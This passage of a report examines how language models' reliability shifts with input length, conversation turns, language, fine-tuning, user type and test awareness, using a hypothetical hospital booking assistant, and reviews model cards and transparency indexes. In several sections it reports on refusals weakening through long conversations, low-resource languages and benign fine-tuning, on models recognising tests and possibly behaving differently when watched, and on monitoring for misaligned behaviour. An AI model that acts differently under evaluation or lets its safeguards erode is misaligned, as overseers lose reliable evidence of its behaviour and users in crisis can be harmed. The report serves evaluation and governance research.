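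The researchers compared these with 1.97 million recorded states from earlier simulations. The records covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the result is little evidence about the quality of VerticalCAS, but it shows how much a large set of tests can miss. The procedure also lists the missing combinations for testers to try next. Even complete coverage would only show that testers had tried each combination at least once, not that the system had behaved correctly.

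Stefani and colleagues call their study, which uses only five variables, a proof of concept. An earlier demonstration by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace used a single low-dimensional feature, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026).

The hospital could use part of this procedure. Two languages, four ranges of message length, ten possible numbers of exchanges and three booking tasks make 240 combinations, few enough to try them all. The published procedure leaves out categories with no natural order, such as language and task, but the hospital could count them in a table.

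The hospital can't use physical laws to rule out combinations of requests. A patient who has just moved an appointment can go on to ask about a blood thinner, for example. The hospital also has no complete list of the subjects that patients may raise. The Fraunhofer report adds that checking the coverage of text requires expensive annotation, and that the check can miss any information nobody annotated.

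### Micro-ODDs

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposed dividing an ODD into small pieces, called micro-ODDs, to deal with the physics of braking. For example, a car travelling at 90 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² stops in about 39 metres. If ice reduces its braking to 1 m/s², it needs about 312 metres. A car that always stayed that far behind the vehicle in front would be safe, but few people would want it.

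With separate micro-ODDs for ice and dry road, engineers can try to prove that a particular following distance is safe in each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right micro-ODD for the road it is on.

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) tried micro-ODDs on a simulated locomotive in a Munich rail yard. They started with one route, in clear weather, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and divided it into four micro-ODDs. They placed cubes with edges of up to three metres along the route instead of listing obstacles such as animals. The 56 test runs exposed several faults. The software detected most of the smaller cubes but had trouble with those of two metres or more.

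The cubes work because the locomotive only has to detect that something is in the way, not identify it. It is hard to think of an equivalent for text, where the hospital needs to know what the patient means. Both studies concern vehicles that sense physical objects, so they give no direct evidence about language.

The hospital could still copy the structure by treating booking, moving and cancelling as separate micro-ODDs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, match each micro-ODD to its own backup. For cancellations, the backup might be a member of staff who confirms the request. But as with the car, it would be uncertain which micro-ODD applies. If the software classifies the question about blood thinners as "moving an operation", the tests for moving operations offer no protection.

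### A language task with a measurable boundary

The Fraunhofer report does describe one language task with a measurable boundary. The task comes from a 2022 study of chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that gets a model to write out intermediate steps. The model reads a text about people flipping a coin and has to work out whether heads or tails is on top. For example, if the coin starts heads up and two people flip it, the answer is heads. The ODD consists of texts with at most two flips, so a text with three is out of scope.

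The claim that no boundary on text can be measured is too strong. A tester could write texts with one, two, three or more flips and plot the model's accuracy against the number of flips, as a car maker plots stopping distance against speed.

The example works because somebody defined the task first, and because the person writing the tests knows how many flips each text contains. With a real message, software would have to work out the number of flips from the text, and "Ana turned the coin over, then changed her mind" could describe one flip or two.

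The hospital could set a similar limit of two booking changes per message. "Move Tuesday to Friday, cancel my scan and book a blood test" would then be out of scope. The limit would restrict how complicated a booking request could be, but it wouldn't separate booking requests from questions about medicines.

### Which conditions can be measured

Five of the seven operating conditions can have measurable limits. Input length and number of turns can be counted. The deployer can list the tools and authority it has granted, and each model version can have an identifier. Software can usually identify the input language, though less certainly for very short or mixed-language messages. A provider could state tested ranges for these conditions, and the hospital could block whatever falls outside them.

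The kind of user is harder to check, because a login can't show that a patient is frightened or that someone else is typing. Intent also matters, though it is not one of the seven conditions, and it may not show in the text. A helpful daughter and a stalker could ask for the time of a patient's appointment in the same words.

Subject matter is hard to measure even when a model covers only one subject. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes language models trained on a single narrow domain, raises the question of where the analysis of one kind of beam ends and general structural mechanics begins. It leaves a formal test of whether a question belongs to the domain as an open engineering problem. Khlaaf's proposed taxonomy doesn't settle this for the hospital, since "human health" covers both appointments and blood thinners.

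A deployer can still measure how well its software recognises a subject. A hospital could have nurses label 1,000 messages as medical or not, then report what share of the medical ones its filter caught. The nurses would disagree about some messages, and the result would hold only for messages like those in the sample, but a regulator could check it. Domain certification, which aims to guarantee a limit on how often a model answers outside its subject, would be a stronger form of the same idea.

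The hospital could also make the subject of a request measurable by replacing free text with buttons for booking, moving and cancelling. Every request would then fall into one of three categories, and nobody could ask about a blood thinner. The hospital would hardly need a general-purpose model, which would fit Relins and Birks's preference for the simplest technology that will do the job.

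## How models fail when operating conditions change

Someone needs to state a model's operating conditions because its performance can vary with the language, the length of the text and the user. Researchers test for this by keeping the task the same and changing one condition. Most of the changes they have tried make models perform worse, though how much worse depends on the model and the condition. Some of the best-known failures have shrunk since researchers first reported them.

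### Input length

Every language model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Some windows now hold a million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) or more. A model may accept a text of that length without using all of it well.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight input lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. Its 6,438 test items covered tasks such as retrieving a passage, answering questions from documents and understanding code. On average, a model's overall score for lengths up to one million tokens was 24.3% lower than its score for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell the least, by 8.5%, and that of GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode fell the most, by 60.5%. Some of the larger drops may reflect smaller context windows, because the testers removed the middle of any text that exceeded a model's window.

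The loss also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 when the range grew to a million tokens, but it still scored 98.0 at learning a task from examples in its input. *LEAPS* (2026) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that recall held fairly steady while state tracking declined. State tracking means following something through a series of changes, such as a dose that doctors have adjusted eight times. Missing one change makes the final answer wrong.

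When models fail on long documents, they often invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no loss. Much of the loss came from models making up answers about things the documents did not contain. For example, GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

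The problem therefore persists in 2026, but it hardly affects the hospital's assistant. A twelve-page discharge letter is about 8,000 tokens, the shortest length in *ATLAS*. Length would matter much more if the hospital attached each patient's full medical record to the conversation.

### Number of turns

People seldom put everything they want into one message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a request arrives in pieces. One of its problems asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the single-turn version, the model receives the whole problem at once. In the multi-turn version, a second model plays the user, asking the question first and then revealing one fact per message.

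The researchers did this with 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They tested 15 models and ran each conversation ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Average performance was 39% lower when the request arrived in pieces. As a control, they put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss.

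They also separated ability from consistency. If $S$ is the set of scores from the ten runs of one instruction, aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ are

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% in the multi-turn version, but unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the problem on a good run, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A hospital that tried each test conversation once could easily see the good run and miss the bad one.

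The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. In a smaller experiment with two models, this began in conversations of only two turns. The hospital's assistant could fail in the same way if a patient writes "I need to move my appointment". It could assume the patient means Tuesday's scan and keep working on that even after the patient mentions the physiotherapist.

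The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, but researchers disagree about its explanation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model fails because it misjudges what the user means, not because it lacks the ability to do the task. If they are right, a deployer could recover some of the lost performance without changing the model. Laban and colleagues had tried one way to do this, repeating everything the user had said so far at each turn. This raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored when given each task in a single message. Providers may be better placed to fix the problem, because they can train the model itself. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to reach 92% to 100%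 of their single-turn performance.

Newer models still lose accuracy over several turns, though less than older ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss was 33%, down from 39%, when Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting a model look things up doesn't remove the loss either, and that a system's single-turn score did not predict how well it would handle several turns.

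All of these experiments used simulated users, whereas *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups, and every model tested got worse. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so the conversation itself may not account for the whole drop. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up, but the automatic judge lacked access to some of the earlier evidence. *ToolTurns* warns that its figures do not isolate the effect of a conversation.

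### Safeguards in long conversations

Long conversations can also weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, says that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", which suggests that it learned at least partly from use.

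OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported further gains in long single conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% where a user might harm others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often ChatGPT still fails. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 60%. OpenAI still calls recognizing risks that emerge slowly a "difficult, long-term challenge".

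The hospital's limit of ten exchanges would therefore help with this failure, at least for now. It would do little about requests split across messages, because models start to lose track within two turns.

### Input language

In an experiment close to the hospital's situation, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026, *OmnilingualGAIA2*) gave seven AI agents tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. They then translated the tasks and the apps' contents into ten other languages, including Spanish, Turkish, Hindi and Mandarin.

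Every agent scored lower in languages other than English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% to 73.6%. These figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. That is generous, because when a patient asks the assistant to reschedule an operation, it gets only one attempt. On single attempts, Claude's gap was 14.0 points.

The researchers traced Claude's failures and attributed about 55% of the gap to the agent and the rest to the test itself, with 35% from faulty translations and 10% from the automatic grader. The agent's mistakes often involved taking the wrong number of actions. Linguists who read some of the transcripts found that Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian often lack the articles and plural endings that show whether a request concerns one thing or several. A patient who wrote in Mandarin to cancel an appointment could therefore have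 all their appointments cancelled.

Larger models may not close the gap between English and other languages. Among four Qwen 3.5 models, the gap grew from 8.1 points for the weakest to 12.7 for the strongest. The stronger models did better in other languages too, but they improved more in English.

All ten languages have tens of millions of speakers, so the study gives no direct evidence about Tigrinya. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tested five models in up to 203 languages. They told the models that they could refuse, but on four kinds of task the models typically responded more than 94% of the time, even though many of the responses were wrong. The hospital can't rely on asking the model which languages it supports, either. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. Mukherjee and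 colleagues want providers to publish a list of supported languages for each version of a model, and models to decline requests in other languages.

#### Refusals in other languages

Older research found that people could get around a model's refusals by translating a harmful request into a language with little training data. The safety gap between languages has largely closed in the biggest models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran an older benchmark, MultiJail, on 13 models and collected 81,900 responses in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was almost zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

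Other models still have a gap. Mistral Large 3's rate of unsafe answers was 8.8 points higher in the low-resource languages, and the small Llama 3.1-8B's was 17.4 points higher, although the paper marks only the Mistral result as significant. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) suggests caution with such figures, because most of the Somali answers from three of the four open-weight models it tested were incoherent or off the subject. A model that fails to refuse in Somali may therefore not be giving useful help with anything harmful.

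*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models that refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages. The researchers could still detect from the models' internal activity that a request was harmful, even when the models answered it.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can separate detection from refusal in the same way. The hospital might fine-tune its model on old telephone transcripts to make it sound like the staff. In 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety behaviour even when the customer does not intend it. Researchers were still investigating why in September 2026 (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026).

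*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small share of the model's parameters, so further training can easily displace it. If the hospital's transcripts nearly always show a receptionist answering straight away, the model may learn to begin with an answer where it used to begin with a refusal. The paper proposes scoring each training example for risk, which would let a deployer remove the riskiest ones first.

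*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three audio models on four harmless datasets raised the rate at which they complied with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The 87% figure came from examples the researchers had filtered by proximity, so an ordinary dataset would probably do less damage. After fine-tuning, the models could still detect harmful requests.

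The damage is also hard to repair. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that a second round of fine-tuning on harmless data only partly restored safe behaviour. This failure has persisted in 2026, at least in models that researchers can retrain themselves. For the hospital, fine-tuning changes the operating conditions as seriously as a new model version does, and the provider's safety results no longer apply after it.

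### Ordinary noise

Patients make typing errors, leave out punctuation and describe the same symptom in different ways. A model should give the same advice regardless. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't, but this evidence is more limited than for the other conditions.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changed the gender, style or format of medical cases while keeping the clinical facts the same. When the gender or style changed, models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did. Presentation also affected the models in the control in Laban and colleagues' experiment, where the bulleted list contained the same facts as the original request. The 15 models kept 95.1% of their performance on average, but the smaller ones kept only 86% to 92%.

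In an Oxford-led trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model correctly told one of them to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

None of this isolates the effect of a misspelt drug name. Larger models seem to tolerate rewording better, so the problem may well have shrunk by 2026, but that is an inference from models released in 2025 or earlier.

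### Kind of user

The Oxford-led trial mainly concerned one operating condition, the kind of user. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or familiar websites.

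When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as the participants using a model at choosing what to do, and better at naming relevant conditions.

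The transcripts show where the knowledge got lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one at some point while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. The rest of the loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

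Doctors deal with the first problem by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests of medical models skip this step because they start from a case somebody has already written up. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and history alone led to the final diagnosis for 66 of them.

The usual tests did not predict the trial's results. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the models scored higher on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions than participants did on naming conditions. In 26 of them, the models' exam scores were also higher than participants' scores for choosing a course of action. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real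 people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people found hard. This is a problem for providers because simulated users are the cheapest way to test a model on many kinds of conversation before release.

People with medical training may benefit much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The cases and questions differed from the Oxford ones, so the two trials are not directly comparable, but they suggest that any statement of operating conditions should list "adult patients" and "clinical staff" separately.

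Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes treated urgent problems as less urgent than they were. The study assessed the models' answers but not what patients did with them, so it can't show whether the gap between the models' performance and their users' has closed. Its authors limit their findings to the operating conditions they tested, including the prompts, configurations and interfaces.

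### Whether the model recognises a test

Testing a car within its operational design domain (ODD) is useful because the car should brake the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In one exception, which emerged in 2015, Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during those tests. A language model can learn to recognize tests even if nobody intends it to.

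In 2025, Anthropic wrote scenarios to test whether its model Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. It withheld the full results because the model often remarked that it was in a test, and the company did not trust that the model would behave the same way in reality. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation from the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and safeguards.

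The 2026 system cards show that models' awareness of being tested has grown. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared to distinguish tests from real use most of the time. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic added that Claude Mythos 5 does not always mention when it is aware of being tested, so counting its remarks would underestimate how often it is aware.

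A deployer may have an advantage here, because messages that patients actually sent probably look less like a test than an invented scenario about blackmail does. The hospital could replay old conversations, with the patients' consent, and compare the assistant's answers with those it gives in normal use.

Tests can also miss a failure for more ordinary reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

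### Who could have found each failure

The positions on who should state the conditions depend on who can know them. The provider could have found a failure before release if a test could reveal it without anything from the deploying hospital. If the test requires the hospital's own patients, data or changes to the model, only the hospital could have found the failure. If the failure shows up only in real use, neither could have found it beforehand. The judgements in the last two columns follow from the studies but are not the researchers' own.

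| Failure | State of the evidence in 2026 | Who could have found it before release | What that would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers get worse with very long inputs | Persists, with large differences between models | Provider | How the model handles this hospital's records |
| Answers get worse when a request arrives in pieces | Narrowed from a 39% loss to 33% | Provider | How patients here split up their requests |
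| Safeguards weaken in long conversations | Improved, by OpenAI's account, but not solved | Provider, by testing long conversations | How real people in distress behave over many hours |
| Agents make more mistakes outside English | Persists in all seven agents tested | Provider | Performance in languages it did not test |
| Refusals weaken in languages with little training data | Largely closed in the biggest models, persists in some others | Provider | The same |
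| Rewording changes the advice | Unclear for 2026 models | Provider | Local dialect, slang and spelling |
| Fine-tuning weakens refusals | Persists | Only the deployer, if it does the fine-tuning | The provider can warn of the general risk but has not seen the altered model |
| Lay people do much worse than the model alone | Unclear, because the trial used models from 2024 | Provider for the general public, only the deployer for its own patients | How patients behave when they are really ill |
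| The model behaves differently in tests | Recognition of tests has increased, with modest effects so far | Neither: the provider can measure recognition but can't observe untested behaviour in a test | How the model behaves when nothing suggests a test |
| Unwanted behaviour during long independent work | OpenAI found it in one model and added safeguards | Neither: OpenAI's existing tests missed it | Behaviour that monitoring has not yet revealed |

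The provider appears in most rows, but nearly all of these studies changed one condition at a time. A real patient may write in Hindi and spread a request over six messages. Suppose an assistant handles 90% of single, complete requests in English. If it loses 33% of that because the request arrives in pieces, and another 11% because of the language, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it had three attempts, its success rate drops to

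$$0.90 \times 0.67 \times 0.89 \approx 0.54.$$

The losses might also overlap or make each other worse. A provider could test many such combinations before release, but it would need the hospital's records to know which ones occur among the hospital's patients.

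## What model cards and usage policies disclose

A provider that finds one of these failures before release can report it in a model card, which describes a model's uses, tests and limits. It can also write a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with the model. A hospital that could look up how a model handles Spanish, hour-long conversations and questions about medicines would have most of what the provider can contribute to specifying the operating conditions. "Model Cards for Model Reporting," the paper that introduced model cards, proposed something close to this, but what providers publish is patchier.

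### What a model card was meant to contain

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that every released model come with one or two pages on how well it performs and under what conditions. They pointed out that makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing how a part performs under different test conditions, but machine learning had no equivalent. For example, companies had already deployed commercial face recognition systems when researchers found that the systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. A card would therefore break down test results by group and condition, and by combinations such as age and sex.

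The proposed card has a field for out-of-scope uses, inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", which is about 75 English words. Software can count tokens, so a deployer could enforce this limit. The hospital would also see that a model with this limit was wrong for its assistant, because most patients write only a few sentences. Another sample entry restricts an image classifier to black-and-white pictures and refers readers to a different classifier for colour.

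These entries resemble the limits in a car's operational design domain (ODD). But Mitchell and colleagues illustrated their proposal with two single-task models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They also let developers define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like. The provider of a language model can list "general-purpose assistant" as the intended use, which leaves hardly any use clearly out of scope.

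### What developers wrote in the early cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined how developers had adopted model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. In October 2022 the site hosted about 75,000 models. Fewer than half had a card, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The researchers identified the sections by keyword, so these figures are approximate. Among cards with a completed section on uses, only 8.1% discussed misuse or unsuitable uses. Developers more often described intended uses, such as writing tweets about Indian politics.

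Developers who reported test results tended to give one average for the whole test set. The hospital's model could have an excellent average even if it failed on nearly every message in Tigrinya, as long as the test set contained few of them.

The most popular models had better cards. Among the 100 most downloaded, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. However, 89.2% of those limitations sections contained disclaimers such as "not intended for production". Sceptics suspect that boundaries like this merely shift blame. This one excludes every serious use, so a deployer learns nothing from it about where the model fails. Some cards did state a usable limit, such as a maximum input of 1,024 tokens.

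The survey predates ChatGPT, and many of the models it covered did only one thing, so its findings describe past practice. They show that developers mostly left out-of-scope uses blank, even when a model's narrow purpose should have made them easy to describe.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Almost all popular open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now have model cards. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% referred to a usage policy.

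The researchers also searched the cards for safety keywords. They found terms about information security for 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers for 256, and harmful bias for 183. A keyword search can't distinguish a detailed test result from a passing mention, so these counts probably overstate how much a deployer can learn from the cards.

Chae and colleagues' more serious criticism is that many claims in the safety sections are "non-operational", meaning that nobody can reproduce them or use them to assess a risk. Their example is a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", which omits how the developer tested the model, what went wrong, and what a user had to do to cause it. They note that such a warning also leaves out realistic situations like role play and gradual escalation over several turns.

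An operational version for the hospital might state that the provider ran 1,000 Spanish conversations in which a patient first asked to move an appointment and then asked about stopping a medicine, and that a named version of the model gave advice in 40 of them. These figures are invented, but the hospital could put them straight into its hazard estimate. It had guessed that the model would answer half of all questions about medicines, which led to one harmed patient about every ten months. With a rate of 4% and the other guesses unchanged, the probability of harm per conversation is

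$$0.01 \times 0.04 \times 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.0000016,$$

or 1 in 625,000. At 5,000 conversations a month, that is one harmed patient in a little over ten years. The hospital might reasonably switch the assistant off on the first estimate and keep it on the second. The generic warning is compatible with both.

Cards also seldom disclose which other models the developer used in training. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to judge its answers. A hospital that downloaded such a model couldn't tell whether it declined medical questions because of the developer's own safety training or because it imitated another model. If researchers later found a fault in that other model, the hospital couldn't know that its assistant might share it.

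How much a model card discloses depends mainly on who developed the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, so a deployer can't assume that a widely used model has a thorough card.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Many of the leading models aren't available for download, so studies of Hugging Face miss them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

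The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored low, with DeepSeek at 32 points, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half of the apparent drop.

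Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM.

The Index also covers many subjects besides operating conditions, such as energy use, pay for data workers and protection for whistleblowers. The table shows where each of the seven operating conditions for a language model would fit in the original model card, and which of the Index's indicators comes closest to it. Neither document uses these seven categories, so the matching is a matter of judgement.

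| Operating condition | Place in the original model card | Closest indicator in the 2025 Index |
|---|---|---|
| Input language | No field of its own | Mix of languages in the training data |
| Input length | Out-of-scope uses, with 100 tokens as an example | None |
| Number of turns | No field of its own | None |
| Kind of user | Primary intended users, and results by group | Permitted and prohibited users |
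| Subject or task | Primary intended uses and out-of-scope uses | Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses |
| Tools and authority granted | No field of its own | Agent protocols that the model supports |
| Model version or modification | Model version and date | Versioning protocol and change log |

The card's "Factors" heading covers anything that may affect performance, so a developer could report results by language or number of turns there. The Index has no indicator for length or number of turns, so a company could score 100 without disclosing that its model handles requests poorly when users spread them over several turns.

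The indicator for input language would help the hospital a good deal, since its staff can't find out how much Tigrinya a model learned from. But it is one of the training-data indicators, on which companies tend to score poorly. The indicators for users and subjects are mostly about permission. A company can earn those points by publishing who may use the model and for what, whether or not it has tested the model for those users and uses.

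The 2025 edition also merged the indicators on limitations, previously a separate group, into a broader group on risks. That group covers whether the company evaluated the risks before release and whether outsiders could repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that most leading models had undergone extensive evaluation, but that companies often gave too little detail for others to reproduce it. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap matters because a model may score well on questions it has already seen and then do worse on the hospital's questions.

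Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed more than those that sell to consumers or to both. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and the next two highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be asking for the information, or these companies may have put more effort into their reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored much higher, so the second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap.

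The Index gives a company the same credit for publishing bad results as good ones, so a high score is not evidence that a model is reliable.

### System cards for the most capable models

The system cards for the most capable models can be very detailed, and in places they do state an operating condition.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that both are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards block certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other fields where knowledge can be used for harm as well as good. The company kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through a verification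 programme.

Here Anthropic has limited both the subject and the kind of user, and it enforces these limits, whereas Tesla left Autosteer's limits in a manual. That counts against the strongest form of the sceptics' view, that nobody can draw a useful boundary around subjects in text. But Anthropic drew this boundary to prevent misuse, and a patient who asks about a blood thinner isn't misusing the model, so the safeguards probably don't affect whether the answer is right.

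The card's structure reflects the same priority. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that follows the card's numbering, shows that the card's first six sections cover training, catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, safeguards, the safety of agents, and alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended). The hospital would have to search these sections for anything about Spanish or long conversations and then work out whether it applied to booking appointments.

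Where Anthropic is worried about catastrophe, it gives the kind of detail that Chae and colleagues want. In one test that Mowshowitz quotes, people worked with Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at helping with literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging how new an idea was. A biologist could act on that, for example by using the model to find papers and asking a colleague whether an idea is original.

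Mowshowitz generally agrees with Anthropic's decisions on biology but complains that it isn't clear what result would have crossed the company's threshold. The complaint applies to other test results too. If a provider reported that its model moved the wrong appointment in 1% of Spanish conversations, the hospital would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. The UN rules for automated driving deal with this by requiring the manufacturer to state its targets as well as its methods.

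OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of its current flagship, contain more about tools and authority. In the system card, OpenAI reports that it monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. If the hospital's assistant ran on Astra, this monitoring would cover its use of the calendar. It might still miss a wrongly cancelled appointment if the assistant had simply misunderstood the patient.

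OpenAI's safety overview describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better when it writes software for OpenAI's staff, but the hospital can't infer much from it about bookings. OpenAI's admission in the model card that Astra is less monitorable than Sol is more useful to a deployer considering an upgrade. A deployer who relied on monitoring as a safeguard would need to check it again before changing versions.

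### Permission is different from reliability

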